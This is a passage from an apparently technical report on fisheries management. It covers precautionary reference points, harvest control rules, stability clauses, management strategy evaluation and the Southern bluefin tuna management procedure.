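Limits also go out of date. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) treats reference points based on MSY as valid for at most 5 to 10 years, because the climate, predators and prey all change. If a stock becomes less productive, scientists may drop the older, more productive years from the calculation, and the limit may fall along with the stock. Lordan and colleagues would allow this only if it does not make management less cautious.

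### The margin for error

Suppose a stock is exactly at its limit. An unbiased estimate will come out too high about half the time, so managers who wait for the estimate to reach the limit will often act too late. ICES therefore calculates a higher level, the precautionary biomass (Bpa), at which action should begin:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Blim is the biomass limit, and σ is the standard error of the logarithm of spawning biomass in the latest year of the assessment. Because σ is measured on a logarithmic scale, a value of 0.2 means a typical error of about 20 percent whether the stock is large or small.

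The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average. If the true biomass is at the limit, there is a 5 percent chance that the estimate will be above Bpa and managers will see no reason to act. Magnusson explains, in the manual for a software package used with ICES advice, that comparing the estimate with Bpa shows whether managers can be at least 95 percent sure that the stock is above its limit.

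For a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2, the trigger is 100,000 × exp(0.329), or about 139,000 tonnes. With a σ of 0.3 it is about 164,000 tonnes, so worse data lead to earlier action. The last column of the table shows what happens if scientists assume a σ of 0.2 and managers use the 139,000-tonne trigger, but the true σ is different.

| True σ | Bpa for a 5% risk (tonnes) | Chance of missing a stock at its limit with a trigger of 139,000 |
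|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 139,000 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 164,000 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 193,000 | 21% |

The 5 percent is a convention and does not come from Annex II. With a σ of 0.2, a 10 percent risk would put the trigger at 129,000 tonnes and a 1 percent risk at 159,000. ICES recognised in its 2001 report that the margin depends partly on how much risk managers will accept.

The 5 percent in the formula covers only the error in this year's estimate. The chance that the stock will fall below its limit in future also depends on recruitment and catches. ICES handles that risk separately by simulating the stock over many years. It lowers its value for FMSY if fishing at that rate would give the stock more than a 5 percent chance of falling below the limit. Some stocks vary so much that they would fail this test even with no fishing. For these stocks, an earlier ICES workshop suggested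 counting only the risk that fishing adds.

Estimates of σ from assessment models can easily be too low, because they do not account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. The confidence interval in Canada's 2026 northern cod assessment implies a σ of about 0.13, which would put the trigger only 23 percent above the limit. Yet the estimate for 2025 fell by 14 percent between one assessment and the next, which is more than one σ. A single revision is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt such a narrow margin. The formula also creates an incentive to report smaller errors, because a smaller σ lowers the trigger and lets fishing continue for longer before managers have to act.

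When a model gives no σ or an unrealistically low one, ICES often sets the trigger at 1.4 times the limit by default, which is equivalent to a σ of about 0.2. This default is sensible when the model's σ is too low, but less suitable when σ is missing because the data are poor. If the true σ is 0.4, for example, the trigger should be almost twice the limit.

The formula also does not protect against bias, where estimates are wrong in the same direction year after year. The biomass estimate for northern cod in 1987 could have been wrong by a factor of two. Covering an error that large would take a multiplier of 2 (σ of about 0.42), so the usual 1.4 would have been far too small.

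Even with an accurate estimate, managers need time to act. Lordan and colleagues cite an earlier ICES workshop, which found that if the trigger and the limit are too close, a small fall in biomass can lead to a large change in fishing mortality and leave the stock little time to respond. With a σ of 0.1, the gap between the trigger and the limit is only 18 percent.

### Whether FMSY is a limit or a target

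When scientists from several organisations compared their methods in February 2000, they found they had interpreted Annex II's minimum standard for limits, FMSY, differently. According to ICES's 2001 report, NAFO's scientists used FMSY as the limit. ICES left FMSY out because it was hard to estimate reliably. Scientists at the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) noted that their own treaty implied FMSY was the target, and put off a decision until they had run simulations for each stock.

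ICES has since included FMSY in its advice, but as a target. In its guidelines, ICES (2017) states that the purpose of its MSY reference points is to provide advice consistent with achieving MSY.

*Fishing to the Limits*, a briefing paper from the conservation group Pew, argues that aiming for the maximum catch is too risky when data are poor, the ocean changes and other species depend on the fish. The growth curve adds an economic argument for a limit, because near its peak a large change in fishing makes little difference to the long-term catch. In the invented stock, fishing at 85 percent of FMSY eventually yields 97,750 tonnes a year instead of 100,000 and leaves 575,000 tonnes of fish in the sea instead of 500,000.

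*The case for a target.* The Law of the Sea Convention and older fisheries treaties make MSY the goal, and governments want the food and income. Going slightly over FMSY is also much less serious than going below a biomass limit. At 10 percent above FMSY, the invented stock settles at 450,000 tonnes and still yields 99,000 a year. ICES's original limit on fishing mortality was a more dangerous rate, one likely to drive the stock down to its biomass limit. Some scientists also think that current estimates of FMSY are too low. Lordan and colleagues describe an analysis of 53 stocks which found that FMSY was on average 50 percent higher than ICES's values, because ICES's calculations leave out some of the ways crowding slows a stock's growth. Others at the workshop warned against extrapolating these effects to stock sizes nobody has observed, and the group did not agree on the proposed correction.

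A lower target also costs money at first. If managers of the invented stock cut fishing from FMSY to 85 percent of it, the first year's catch drops from 100,000 tonnes to 85,000. ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* (2024) found benefits in fishing below FMSY and named these short-term losses as the main drawback.

ICES's 5 percent test deals with much of the danger of collapse, so aiming for FMSY under that test is not reckless. But this approach fits paragraph 7 of Annex II poorly, because a fleet that aims for FMSY will often exceed it. The treaty supports treating FMSY as a limit, and the growth curve suggests that doing so reduces the catch only slightly once the stock has adjusted.

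### Revising the two frameworks

Two ICES workshops tried to simplify how scientists set reference points. The first proposed using the hockey-stick bend only where it is clear. For stocks that depend on occasional very good years of recruitment, the limit would be the lowest biomass that had produced one. For all other stocks, it would be a fraction of unfished biomass, for instance 10 to 25 percent. The workshop wanted to reduce the role of judgement because the existing guidelines left so much room for interpretation that outsiders could not reproduce the limits. Accompanying simulations of 64 stocks suggested that simple standards chosen according to a stock's productivity could keep risk low and catches close to the maximum.

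Lordan and colleagues report that the 58 participants in the second workshop, held online in January 2022, could not agree to adopt the new system. About two thirds of the stocks with full assessments would have received a limit based on unfished biomass, which scientists cannot estimate well after centuries of fishing. Critics wanted the simulations to use recruitment curves fitted to each stock instead of generic ones. Some participants also worried that scientists would be making decisions that belonged to managers. The old method hides judgement in the choice of data and curve. The proposed system would move much of that judgement into a single percentage, which outsiders could see but which might not suit the stock.

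The 2024 ICES workshop tested the ideas on more than 20 stocks and recommended a compromise. Scientists would stop using the lowest biomass on record as the limit for stocks with no clear recruitment pattern. The workshop also recommended that they calculate each limit as a share of unfished biomass, mainly as a check, and keep the limit above any Allee threshold they can estimate.

NAFO went further towards simple defaults. Its members approved a revised framework in September 2024 (NAFO, 2024), which sets the limit on fishing mortality at FMSY and the target at 85 percent of FMSY. This gap is narrow enough that, if the error in fishing mortality has a σ of 0.2, managers who aim for the target have about a 21 percent chance of exceeding the limit. The chance falls to 5 percent only if σ is about 0.1.

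The biomass margin is much wider. NAFO's default limit is 30 percent of BMSY and its trigger is 75 percent, so action starts at two and a half times the limit. Its earlier framework, like ICES's, based the margin on the error in the estimate, but the new margin is the same for every stock that uses the defaults. For the invented stock, the trigger is 375,000 tonnes and the limit is 150,000. If the assessment puts biomass at twice its true value, managers will start to act when the true biomass is 187,500 tonnes, still above the limit. The ICES default would not protect the stock from an error that large. But both of NAFO's levels depend on BMSY, so estimating BMSY at half its true value halves both the limit and the trigger.

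NAFO's scientists have kept some room for judgement. In the *Scientific Council Intersessional and Precautionary Approach Working Group Meeting* (2024), they ranked the ways of estimating a biomass limit, with recruitment data first, then the lowest biomass from which the stock has recovered, then the default of 30 percent of BMSY, and finally a fraction of unfished biomass. In 2025, NAFO scientists compared several methods of estimating FMSY and BMSY for cod on the Flemish Cap, a fishing ground east of Newfoundland.

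The working group that recommended the framework also advised members to consider phasing it in where it would change the TAC a lot. Members could use that advice to postpone the largest cuts.

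## Writing the rule that turns an estimate into a catch limit

Managers must respond when a stock falls to its trigger point, and the harvest control rule determines how much they cut the catch. A hypothetical stock has a biomass limit of 100,000 tonnes and a trigger point of 140,000 tonnes, based on ICES's default margin of 1.4 times the limit. While the stock is healthy, fleets may take 20 percent of it each year (the harvest rate), so the total allowable catch (TAC) at the trigger point is 28,000 tonnes. If scientists then report that the stock has fallen by a quarter, to 105,000 tonnes, the new TAC could be anything from 28,000 tonnes to less than 3,000, depending on the rule.

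### The main forms of rule

A constant catch rule keeps the TAC at 28,000 tonnes. Fleets and processors can plan around it, but the catch becomes a growing share of the stock as the stock shrinks. A constant rate rule always allows 20 percent of the stock to be caught, so the catch falls in proportion to the stock. A step rule changes the rate at set levels, for example by halving it below the trigger. It is easy to explain, but an estimate of 140,000 tonnes then gives a TAC of 28,000 and an estimate of 139,000 gives 13,900, so members have a strong incentive to dispute a difference of a thousand tonnes in the estimate.

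A sloping rule avoids this cliff by lowering the rate gradually. With B as the estimated biomass, the rule is

harvest rate = 20% × B/140,000 if B is below 140,000, and 20% otherwise

catch = harvest rate × B.

At 105,000 tonnes, the rate is 15 percent and the catch is 15,750 tonnes. The stock has fallen by 25 percent, but the catch has fallen by 44 percent because fleets take a smaller share of the stock when it is smaller.

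The rule can also lower the rate to zero while some of the stock remains. If fishing stops at a cut-off C, the rate between C and the trigger is 20% × (B − C)/(140,000 − C). In the last row of the table, the cut-off is the limit of 100,000 tonnes.

| Rule | Catch at 140,000 tonnes | Catch at 105,000 tonnes | Catch at 70,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant catch | 28,000 (20%) | 28,000 (27%) | 28,000 (40%) |
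| Constant rate | 28,000 (20%) | 21,000 (20%) | 14,000 (20%) |
| Step, half the rate below the trigger | 28,000 (20%) | 10,500 (10%) | 7,000 (10%) |
| Slope with no cut-off | 28,000 (20%) | 15,750 (15%) | 7,000 (10%) |
| Slope with a cut-off at the limit | 28,000 (20%) | 2,625 (2.5%) | 0 |

Rules that cut the fishing rate when a stock falls below a threshold are common but far from universal. Zahner (2023), in *Operational Harvest Control Rules and their Application to a Recovering Forage Fish*, found them for 57 of 109 stocks in Canada, 88 of 240 that ICES advises on, 124 of 507 in the United States and 23 of 89 in Australia. Managers tend to reserve them for stocks with good data.

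The evidence favours sloping rules over constant ones, mainly because of how they perform when a stock is low. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* (2024) simulated North Sea cod under a range of models and climate futures. No constant catch or constant fishing rate met the sustainability targets throughout, although a constant rate was safer than a constant catch. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* cites a comparison of rules for tuna in which sloping rules generally left more fish in the sea while reducing catches only slightly.

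If the only aim is a large long-term catch, the shape of the rule may matter little. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery*, simulated walleye in Canadian lakes, where a huge brood appears about once in 40 years. They compared a constant harvest rate of 13 percent, a standard Canadian sloping rule, a slope tuned by computer search and a rule learned by a neural network. Total harvests over 1,000 simulated years averaged 237, 229, 253 and 250 units respectively, and results for the same rule typically varied by about 25 units between runs. Yet the tuned slope allowed a harvest rate of up to 63 percent when fish were plentiful. The studyScored only the harvest and did not measure the risk of depletion, which is the main reason to have a slope.

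### Where the slope starts and whether fishing stops

Starting the slope at a higher biomass gives managers more time, but it also cuts catches more often when nothing is wrong. A stock fished at FMSY fluctuates around BMSY, so a slope that starts there reduces the catch in many ordinary years. NAFO's default slope starts at 75 percent of BMSY, which avoids some of these cuts. Canada's default rule starts at 80 percent and reaches zero at 40 percent.

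Da-Rocha and colleagues, whose model supports a cut-off at half of BMSY, also derived how steep the slope should be. For every 1 percent that biomass is below its target, fishing mortality should be 2 percent below its own target. If the target in the worked example were 140,000 tonnes, a stock 25 percent below it would be fished at half the full rate, and the catch would be 10,500 tonnes instead of 15,750.

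A cut-off at the limit protects the stock most directly, but it makes the slope very steep when the trigger is only 1.4 times the limit. If the stock is really 105,000 tonnes, an estimate of 95,000 would close the fishery, while one of 115,000 would allow a catch of 8,625 tonnes, and errors of that size are routine. Managers who want fishing to stop at the limit therefore need a wider gap between the limit and the trigger, or can expect frequent closures and reopenings.

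Some rules close fisheries. The United States allows no directed fishing for Pacific sardine when the stock is below 150,000 tonnes, and Kvamsdal and colleagues report that managers closed the fishery quickly in April 2015 when the estimate fell below that level. The European Union's 2008 plan for North Sea cod halved fishing mortality from 0.4 to 0.2 when the stock was below its limit, but did not stop fishing.

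Closing a fishery does not guarantee that the stock will recover. In Prince William Sound, Alaska, the rule for herring forbids fishing when the stock is below 19,958 tonnes and raises the harvest rate to 20 percent at 38,875 tonnes. According to Zahner, the fishery has been closed since 1999 without the stock recovering, and closures since the late 1990s have cost local communities more than $250 million. The rule also lets managers keep the fishery closed after the stock rises above the lower level, and they have done so. Bessell-Browne, Punt and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies*, describe Australian stocks that show no sign of recovery after more than 15 years without targeted fishing. These cases weaken the claim that the later gains from a closure will make up for its losses, but they do not show that fishing would have been harmless.

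### Limits on yearly change

Fishing companies and processors want steady catches, so some rules include a stability clause, which limits how much the TAC can change from one year to the next. In the worked example, the sloping rule gives a TAC of 15,750 tonnes, but a 20 percent limit on changes would keep it at 22,400. Fleets would then take 21 percent of the stock, a higher rate than before the decline. Even if the stock held steady at 105,000 tonnes, the TAC would not reach 15,750 until the third year.

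Such a clause now largely determines the catch limit for Pacific saury, a small fish that several Asian fleets catch and a regional body, the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC), manages. NPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure for Pacific Saury* (2026) contains a slope of the same form as the worked example, starting at BMSY, and limits yearly change to 10 percent. NPFC's *16th Meeting of the Small Scientific Committee on Pacific Saury Report* (2025) shows that the slope alone produced a catch of 91,180 tonnes for 2026. The clause raised this to 182,250 tonnes, which is 10 percent below the 2025 limit of 202,500.

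With cuts of 10 percent a year, the limit would take eight years to reach 91,180 tonnes, assuming the estimate stayed the same. By that December meeting, members had reported catching a total of about 163,000 tonnes in 2025. A limit of 182,250 tonnes would therefore not have forced the fleets as a whole to catch less, although Taiwan's fleet had stopped in September when it reached its own share.

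Zahner, Goethel and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing alternative harvest strategies to address robustness to recruitment variability and uncertainty*, tested the effect of these clauses on Alaska sablefish. They ran ten strategies, including one with no fishing, 200 times each under three patterns of recruitment. In the harshest, recruitment stayed near its lowest recorded level for 20 years. The spawning stock fell below 52,500 tonnes, the level at which the fishery would need a rebuilding plan, under every strategy that allowed fishing. It fell below that level after 7 years with a 5 percent limit on yearly change, and after 11 years under a rule that set a lower fishing rate throughout. The stability clauses also kept catches low after recruitment returned to normal, so the stock recovered slightly sooner but the fleets missed fish they could otherwise have caught. When recruitment varied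 as it had in the past, the clauses made little difference to the average catch or stock size.

Bessell-Browne and colleagues report a consistent finding across many simulation studies that strategies designed for stable catches carry a higher risk of overfishing and, eventually, of closures. Designers have several ways to reduce that risk:

- *Switch the clause off when the stock is low.* ICES applies its stability clauses only above the trigger. In the worked example this would restore the cut to 15,750 tonnes.
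- *Limit increases only.* Zahner and colleagues suggest this "slow up, fast down" approach for sablefish. Its cost is that a mistaken cut takes time to undo. If the estimate of 105,000 tonnes proved wrong and the stock was still at 140,000, increases of 20 percent a year would take four years to bring the TAC back to 28,000.
- *Cap the catch in good years.* In the sablefish simulations, a ceiling of 25,000 tonnes made catches much steadier, with little loss of average catch in two of the three recruitment patterns. It does not delay cuts.

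For most shared stocks, suspending the clause when the stock is below the trigger is probably the best compromise. It keeps catches steady while the stock is healthy and still allows a full cut when one is needed.

The rule also has to specify which provision takes priority when two conflict. Kvamsdal and colleagues describe a 2004 recovery plan for North Sea cod that limited TAC changes to 15 percent but also required the spawning stock to grow by 30 percent a year. These requirements could conflict, and in practice the 15 percent limit prevailed. Members do not always respect a stability clause when it holds catches down. A 10 percent limit would have allowed a TAC of 473,000 tonnes for Northeast Arctic cod in 2009, but Norway and Russia set the limit aside and agreed on 525,000.

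### How often the rule runs and whether it binds

Running the rule every year lets the catch limit follow changes in the stock but requires a new estimate each time. ICCAT has considered procedures for Atlantic tuna that set the TAC for two or three years at once, and the International Pacific Halibut Commission (2024) has considered moving from annual to less frequent assessments. Longer intervals save money and give fleets more certainty, but they are riskier when a stock is falling. If the stock in the worked example drops by 10 percent a year while the TAC stays at 28,000 tonnes, fleets are taking 25 percent of the stock by the third year, when running the rule annually would have allowed 16 percent. Saury are short-lived, so a three-year interval would suit them badly.

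A stability clause also becomes stricter as the interval between runs of the rule grows. If the catch limit can change by at most 20 percent per run, and the rule runs every third year, it can change by only 20 percent in three years.

The formula's result may be binding on members or only advisory. A 2024 proposal at ICCAT stated that the first output of one procedure, 14,769 tonnes, "shall apply in 2025". ICES advice has no legal force, and governments use it as a starting point for negotiation.

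The saury rule falls between the two. The measure applies it "unless otherwise decided by the Commission". When members cut the limit by 10 percent in March 2025, a Japanese official told Takeuchi (*North Pacific Fisheries Council approves 10% cut to Pacific saury quota*, 2025) that the reduction was "automatically triggered". The next year's reduction was not automatic. China had rejected the stock assessment, so the scientists passed on the rule's result as information instead of agreed advice. Japan proposed another 10 percent cut, but members agreed on 5 percent (Bernama, *Japan, 8 Others Agree To Cut 2026 Saury Quota By 5 Pct*, 2026). The resulting limit of 192,375 tonnes is more than twice the limit that the slope alone gave.

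### Biased estimates and late data

A slope magnifies the effect of errors in the estimate. Above the trigger, an estimate that is 10 percent too high raises the catch by 10 percent. On a slope with no cut-off, the catch is proportional to the square of the estimated biomass, so the same error raises it by 21 percent, and an estimate of twice the true biomass can quadruple it. If scientists estimate 140,000 tonnes and later revise that year's figure down to 105,000, fleets have taken 28,000 tonnes when the revised figure would have allowed only 15,750.

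This supports a wide margin above the limit, but not a constant fishing rate, which would allow even more fishing on a depleted stock. A stability clause does not solve the problem either. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025), in *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management*, simulated assessments that put the overfishing limit 25 percent too high or too low. Of the four rules they compared, one that limited changes in the fishing rate gave the most stable catches but increased the risk for depleted stocks.

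Bias can also make a stock look worse than it is. China argued that the saury assessments missed a recovery visible in catch rates and larger fish, and that their estimates shifted each time new data came in. Other members accepted that the assessments were uncertain but saw this as a reason for caution. An outside expert advised that the future management procedure for saury should not depend on the assessment if it has major uncertainties, and suggested testing simpler alternatives. One option is to calculate the TAC directly from surveys or catch rates. This avoids a dispute over the model, but catch rates can also be misleading, as they were for northern cod.

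A sound catch rule can fail if the data arrive too late. From 1979, the rule for Icelandic capelin was to leave 400,000 tonnes of fish to spawn. Scientists recommended opening each season with a low quota and raising it after a survey, but managers set the opening quotas without adequate knowledge of the stock. Kvamsdal and colleagues conclude that the catches were probably too large. The spawning stock collapsed, and a moratorium followed in 1982. Managers kept the 400,000-tonne rule but began basing the opening quota on a survey from the previous year.

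In the early 2000s the autumn surveys found too few young capelin to support an opening quota, so the fishery stayed closed until a later survey had measured the adults. Later research suggested that the capelin had moved, partly out of the survey area. The precaution probably prevented some fishing that the stock could have supported. But the missing data delayed fishing rather than protection, as Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement intends.

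### When the stock's productivity changes

When scientists lower the limit for a stock that has become less productive, the trigger falls with it. Suppose the trigger in the worked example drops from 140,000 to 105,000 tonnes. For a stock of 105,000 tonnes, the harvest rate then returns to 20 percent and the catch rises from 15,750 to 21,000 tonnes. Fleets take a third more from a stock of the same size, even though it is less able to replace what they catch.

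Bessell-Browne and colleagues describe this problem with rules that continually recalculate what the biomass would be without fishing under current conditions. In simulations of declining productivity, such rules raised the fishing rate and left smaller stocks, with a small gain in catch. The rules lowered their biomass levels but kept the same fishing mortality target. If scientists also lowered the full harvest rate in the worked example from 20 to 15 percent, the catch at a biomass of 105,000 tonnes would stay at 15,750 tonnes.

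Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, found a stronger case for adjusting the rule. They tested four policies on plausible histories of three stocks, using either a fixed or a changing fishing target, with or without a link to biomass. The rule that combined a biomass link with changing targets kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and gave larger catches in good ones. Its advantage depends on strong productivity changes that last for decades and on managers responding quickly. A fixed rule does better where the signal is weak or assessments lag.

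Scientists often cannot tell at the time which situation they are in. In Australia, they treated low recruitment of jackass morwong as a single drop to a new level and changed the assessment and the rule to match. Later assessments indicated that recruitment had probably been declining all along, and the stock is now overfished. For Iberian sardine, they made the opposite mistake and assumed a lasting fall in productivity shortly before a period of strong recruitment.

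Another approach is to put an environmental measurement into the formula. For Pacific sardine the United States uses

catch = (B − 150,000) × f × 0.87,

where 0.87 is the share of the stock assumed to be in US waters and f varies between 5 and 20 percent with the sea temperature of the previous three years. At a biomass of 400,000 tonnes, temperature alone can move the catch between 10,875 and 43,500 tonnes. In 2011 a flawed reanalysis led managers to remove temperature from the rule, and they restored it in 2014 with a different temperature index. Bessell-Browne and colleagues note that rules of this kind are rare and perform only slightly better than simpler ones.

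Wrongly lowering the trigger is a worse mistake than wrongly keeping it. In the worked example, fleets lose 5,250 tonnes of catch in a year if managers wrongly keep the old trigger, but wrongly lowering it increases fishing on a stock that may still be declining. Managers can therefore reasonably cut the harvest rate on early evidence of lower productivity, but should require much stronger evidence before lowering the trigger.

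## Testing the rule before adoption and limiting exceptions

Managers cannot know whether a stock will keep varying as it has in the past or decline for years, so before choosing a harvest control rule they can have scientists test each candidate on simulated stocks of both kinds. This method is called management strategy evaluation. South African scientists first used it to choose a rule for anchovy, and the International Whaling Commission has used it since the late 1980s. The test covers the whole management procedure (the data, the method of estimating the stock and the harvest control rule), because a rule that works with good surveys may fail with poor ones.

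### How the test works

*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps. Managers first put their aims into numbers, such as a 75 percent chance of rebuilding the stock within ten years. Scientists then build a set of operating models that simulate the stock and its fishery under different assumptions about what is unknown. For example, the models may differ in whether they assume one population or two, or whether fleets report all their catch or hide some of it. Scientists fit the models to real data and discard those that cannot reproduce the past. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies*, they often test hundreds of scenarios.

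The test then applies each candidate procedure to each simulated stock, year by year. Suppose it applies the earlier sloping rule, which allows a 20 percent harvest rate above 140,000 tonnes and has no cut-off, in a year when the true biomass is 120,000 tonnes.

1. The program adds a random error, as a real survey would, and passes the rule an estimate of 135,000 tonnes.
2. The rule turns that estimate into a TAC of about 26,000 tonnes.
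3. The program assumes that fleets exceed the TAC by 5 percent and removes 27,300 tonnes. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) include such overruns as a standard step.
4. The program adds the year's growth, say 20,000 tonnes, which leaves 112,700 tonnes for the next year.

With a perfect estimate, the total allowable catch (TAC) would have been about 20,600 tonnes. The program repeats the cycle over simulated decades, then starts again with new random errors. Because each year's catch affects the next year's data, the test shows whether a procedure corrects its own mistakes. A projection that holds the catch constant cannot show this and, as Punt and colleagues point out, overstates the risk.

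Scientists score each procedure on average catch, variation in catch and effect on the stock, at a minimum. They usually rely on a reference set of the most plausible models and use a second set of less likely ones to check for serious failures. Managers can reject any procedure that misses a minimum standard, but choosing among the rest is a policy decision because calculations cannot determine how much catch to give up for a steadier supply. In South Africa, some managers have run simulated stocks themselves, using only the data they would have in practice, to better understand these trade-offs.

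The scores are better for comparing procedures than for measuring absolute risk. Scientists testing rules for bowhead whales ran each trial 100 times. If a procedure's true risk is 5 percent, 100 runs can easily give an estimate from 1 to 10 percent. The 10,000 runs used for Pacific sardine would narrow this range to between 4.6 and 5.4 percent, but extra runs cannot correct a wrong model. Punt and colleagues therefore warn against standards that depend on extreme probabilities, such as a 0.1 percent yearly chance of overfishing. A simulated risk of 5 percent is a good reason to prefer one procedure to another, but weaker evidence that the procedure meets the "very low" risk standard in Annex II.

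### Why a rule can be easier to agree on than a quota

Pew compares this approach to agreeing on the rules before playing the game. Unlike negotiators setting next year's TAC, states choosing a procedure for the next twenty years do not know in which years it will cut the catch, so they have more reason to judge it on its long-term results. However, they can usually work out the first TAC that each candidate procedure would give.

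Simulation testing also lets states agree on a rule without agreeing on the condition of the stock. In an ordinary assessment, scientists choose one best model, and a member that dislikes the resulting total allowable catch can dispute the model, as China did with Pacific saury. In a simulation test, scientists can include the models that each side prefers and look for a procedure that performs acceptably under all of them. Punt and colleagues report that using a set of models made it much easier for the scientists advising on southern bluefin tuna to reach consensus.

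Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies of Harvest Strategies in Global Fisheries* reports that Canada cut its pollock quota for 2016–17 without controversy under a tested procedure. But a single government controls that fishery, so the case is weaker evidence that such a procedure would work in an international body whose members can refuse to cooperate.

Managers can also start testing a rule too early. Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations*, argue that people facing a hard choice tend to ask for more information and delay unless the decision is urgent. They would reserve full evaluations, which involve fishing companies and other interested groups, mainly for cases where a binding decision is due.

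### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is the shared tuna stock on which this approach has been tested longest. It is managed by the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members include Japan, Australia, Indonesia and New Zealand. CCSBT's technical specification describes an earlier breakdown in decision-making, when members disagreed about the state of the stock and how to assess it, and had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a total allowable catch (TAC). Work on a procedure began in 2002 and took nine years, partly because scientists had to start again after discovering that fleets had seriously under-reported their catches.

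Members adopted the first version, the Bali Procedure, in 2011. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) calls it the first comprehensively evaluated procedure for an internationally managed tuna stock. The procedure set the TAC from an aerial survey of young fish and the catch rates of longline vessels. The goal was a 70 percent chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20 percent of its unfished level by 2035.

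After the aerial survey ended, members replaced the Bali Procedure in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* gives the new goal as a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 percent of the unfished level by 2035. The new procedure must also meet the original goal. It sets the TAC for three years at a time, and each change must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

The Cape Town Procedure uses three kinds of data. Japanese longline catch rates track the abundance of fish of the ages those vessels catch. For adults, scientists use DNA to find parents and offspring, or half-siblings, among the fish they sample, and fewer matches indicate a larger spawning stock. For two-year-olds, they take tissue from live fish, release the fish and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. In 2016 they sampled and released 2,952 fish, then tested 15,389 from the catch and found 20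 matches, which gives an estimate of 2,952 × 15,389 / 20, or about 2.27 million two-year-olds.

The rule combines the three as

next TAC = current TAC × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × juvenile term.

The juvenile term is 1 when the five-year average is between 1 million and 2.6 million two-year-olds. Outside that range, it responds more strongly to low averages than to high ones. If the other terms are zero, an average 20 percent below the lower bound cuts the TAC by 28 percent, while one 20 percent above the upper bound raises it by only 5 percent. The limit on changes weakens this protection. From a TAC of 20,647 tonnes, a 28 percent cut would be about 5,900 tonnes, but the rule could cut only 3,000, and the rest would have to wait three years.

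Scientists still carry out a full stock assessment every three years, but they do not use it to calculate the total allowable catch (TAC), so a dispute over the assessment does not have to delay setting the TAC.

The TAC was 17,647 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2023 and 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026, according to CCSBT. In 2026 members raised it to 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. The latest assessment, summarised by CCSBT, puts the stock's reproductive output at 28 percent of the unfished level, with a range of 21 to 37 percent. That is about the level that gives MSY, and fishing mortality is 55 percent of FMSY. CCSBT now expects the stock to reach the 30 percent goal by 2028, seven years early.

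The recovery is real, but smaller than some accounts suggest. CCSBT's summary of the Bali Procedure describes a rise from about 5 percent of the original spawning biomass in 2010 to 20 percent in 2020. The 5 percent appears to come from an older measure that counts only fish aged ten and over. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) uses reproductive output throughout and gives 10 percent in 2009 and 20 percent in 2020, so the stock doubled rather than quadrupled. The low point also came two years before members adopted the procedure, so the procedure cannot explain the start of the recovery.

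So far the procedure has only held the TAC steady or raised it. Members have followed it while it gave them more fish, but nobody yet knows whether they would accept a large cut. They also still argue over national shares. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) reports that the contentious issue in 2025 was Indonesia's request for a larger share, not the total catch. Other bodies are also moving toward agreed procedures. AgNavigator's *Tuna talks progress* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in 2026 on a method for setting Pacific bluefin quotas.

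### Exceptional circumstances

A procedure can be relied on only within the range of conditions covered by its tests. Many procedures therefore include an exceptional circumstances clause, which sets out what happens when the stock or its data fall outside that range. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* allow only the scientific committee to decide whether circumstances are exceptional, and prohibit using the clause for "tinkering" with the TAC.

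Every year the committee checks for missing data, new knowledge about the stock, major changes in the fishery, catches above the TAC, and survey or catch-rate results outside the 95 percent range of the simulations. If it finds exceptional circumstances, it must judge how serious they are in the same year. It may simply advise more research or a review of the procedure. If the TAC looks dangerously high, the committee can treat the procedure's figure as an upper bound and use an urgent new assessment to work out the cut. The members then decide what to do.

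The committee has to judge how severe each alarm is because false alarms are common. Even if the models are right, each data series has a 5 percent chance of falling outside its range in any year. With three independent series, the chance of at least one alarm is 14 percent in any year and about 60 percent over six years. If every alarm reopened the TAC, members would soon be back to negotiating it. In 2012 an aerial survey result was on the lower edge of the tested range, but the committee did not change the TAC because simulations had shown that the Bali Procedure could cope with poor recruitment.

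If an exceptions clause is triggered often, that can also mean the tests were too narrow, and a clause that applies every year has in effect replaced the rule. NAFO's procedure for Greenland halibut has a similar clause, and Pew reports that extreme survey results triggered it every year from 2011 to about 2016.

For southern bluefin, the greater danger has been following the rule when its data are doubtful. In *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) found that the latest catch-rate figure was the highest since the series began in 1969 and on the edge of the tested range. Japanese vessels now fish in fewer places, and the statistical model had assigned high catch rates to some areas where nobody had fished. This index was the main reason the rule gave the maximum increase of 3,000 tonnes. The next year's figure was also high, and in 2026 the committee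 declared it exceptional but kept the recommended increase, reasoning that the trend was positive and the risk to the stock was low.

That reasoning is partly circular, since it relies on the trend in the index that was in doubt. Rising catch rates had misled the assessors of northern cod. But the genetic data on adult tuna were within the expected range, and recent estimates of two-year-olds were rising. If fleets caught the full new TAC from a stock of the present size, fishing mortality would rise only to about 70 percent of FMSY, though that figure is not fully independent because the assessment behind it also uses catch rates. The increase was defensible, but postponing it until scientists had reviewed the index would have been more cautious, and the fleets would have forgone at most 3,000 tonnes a year.

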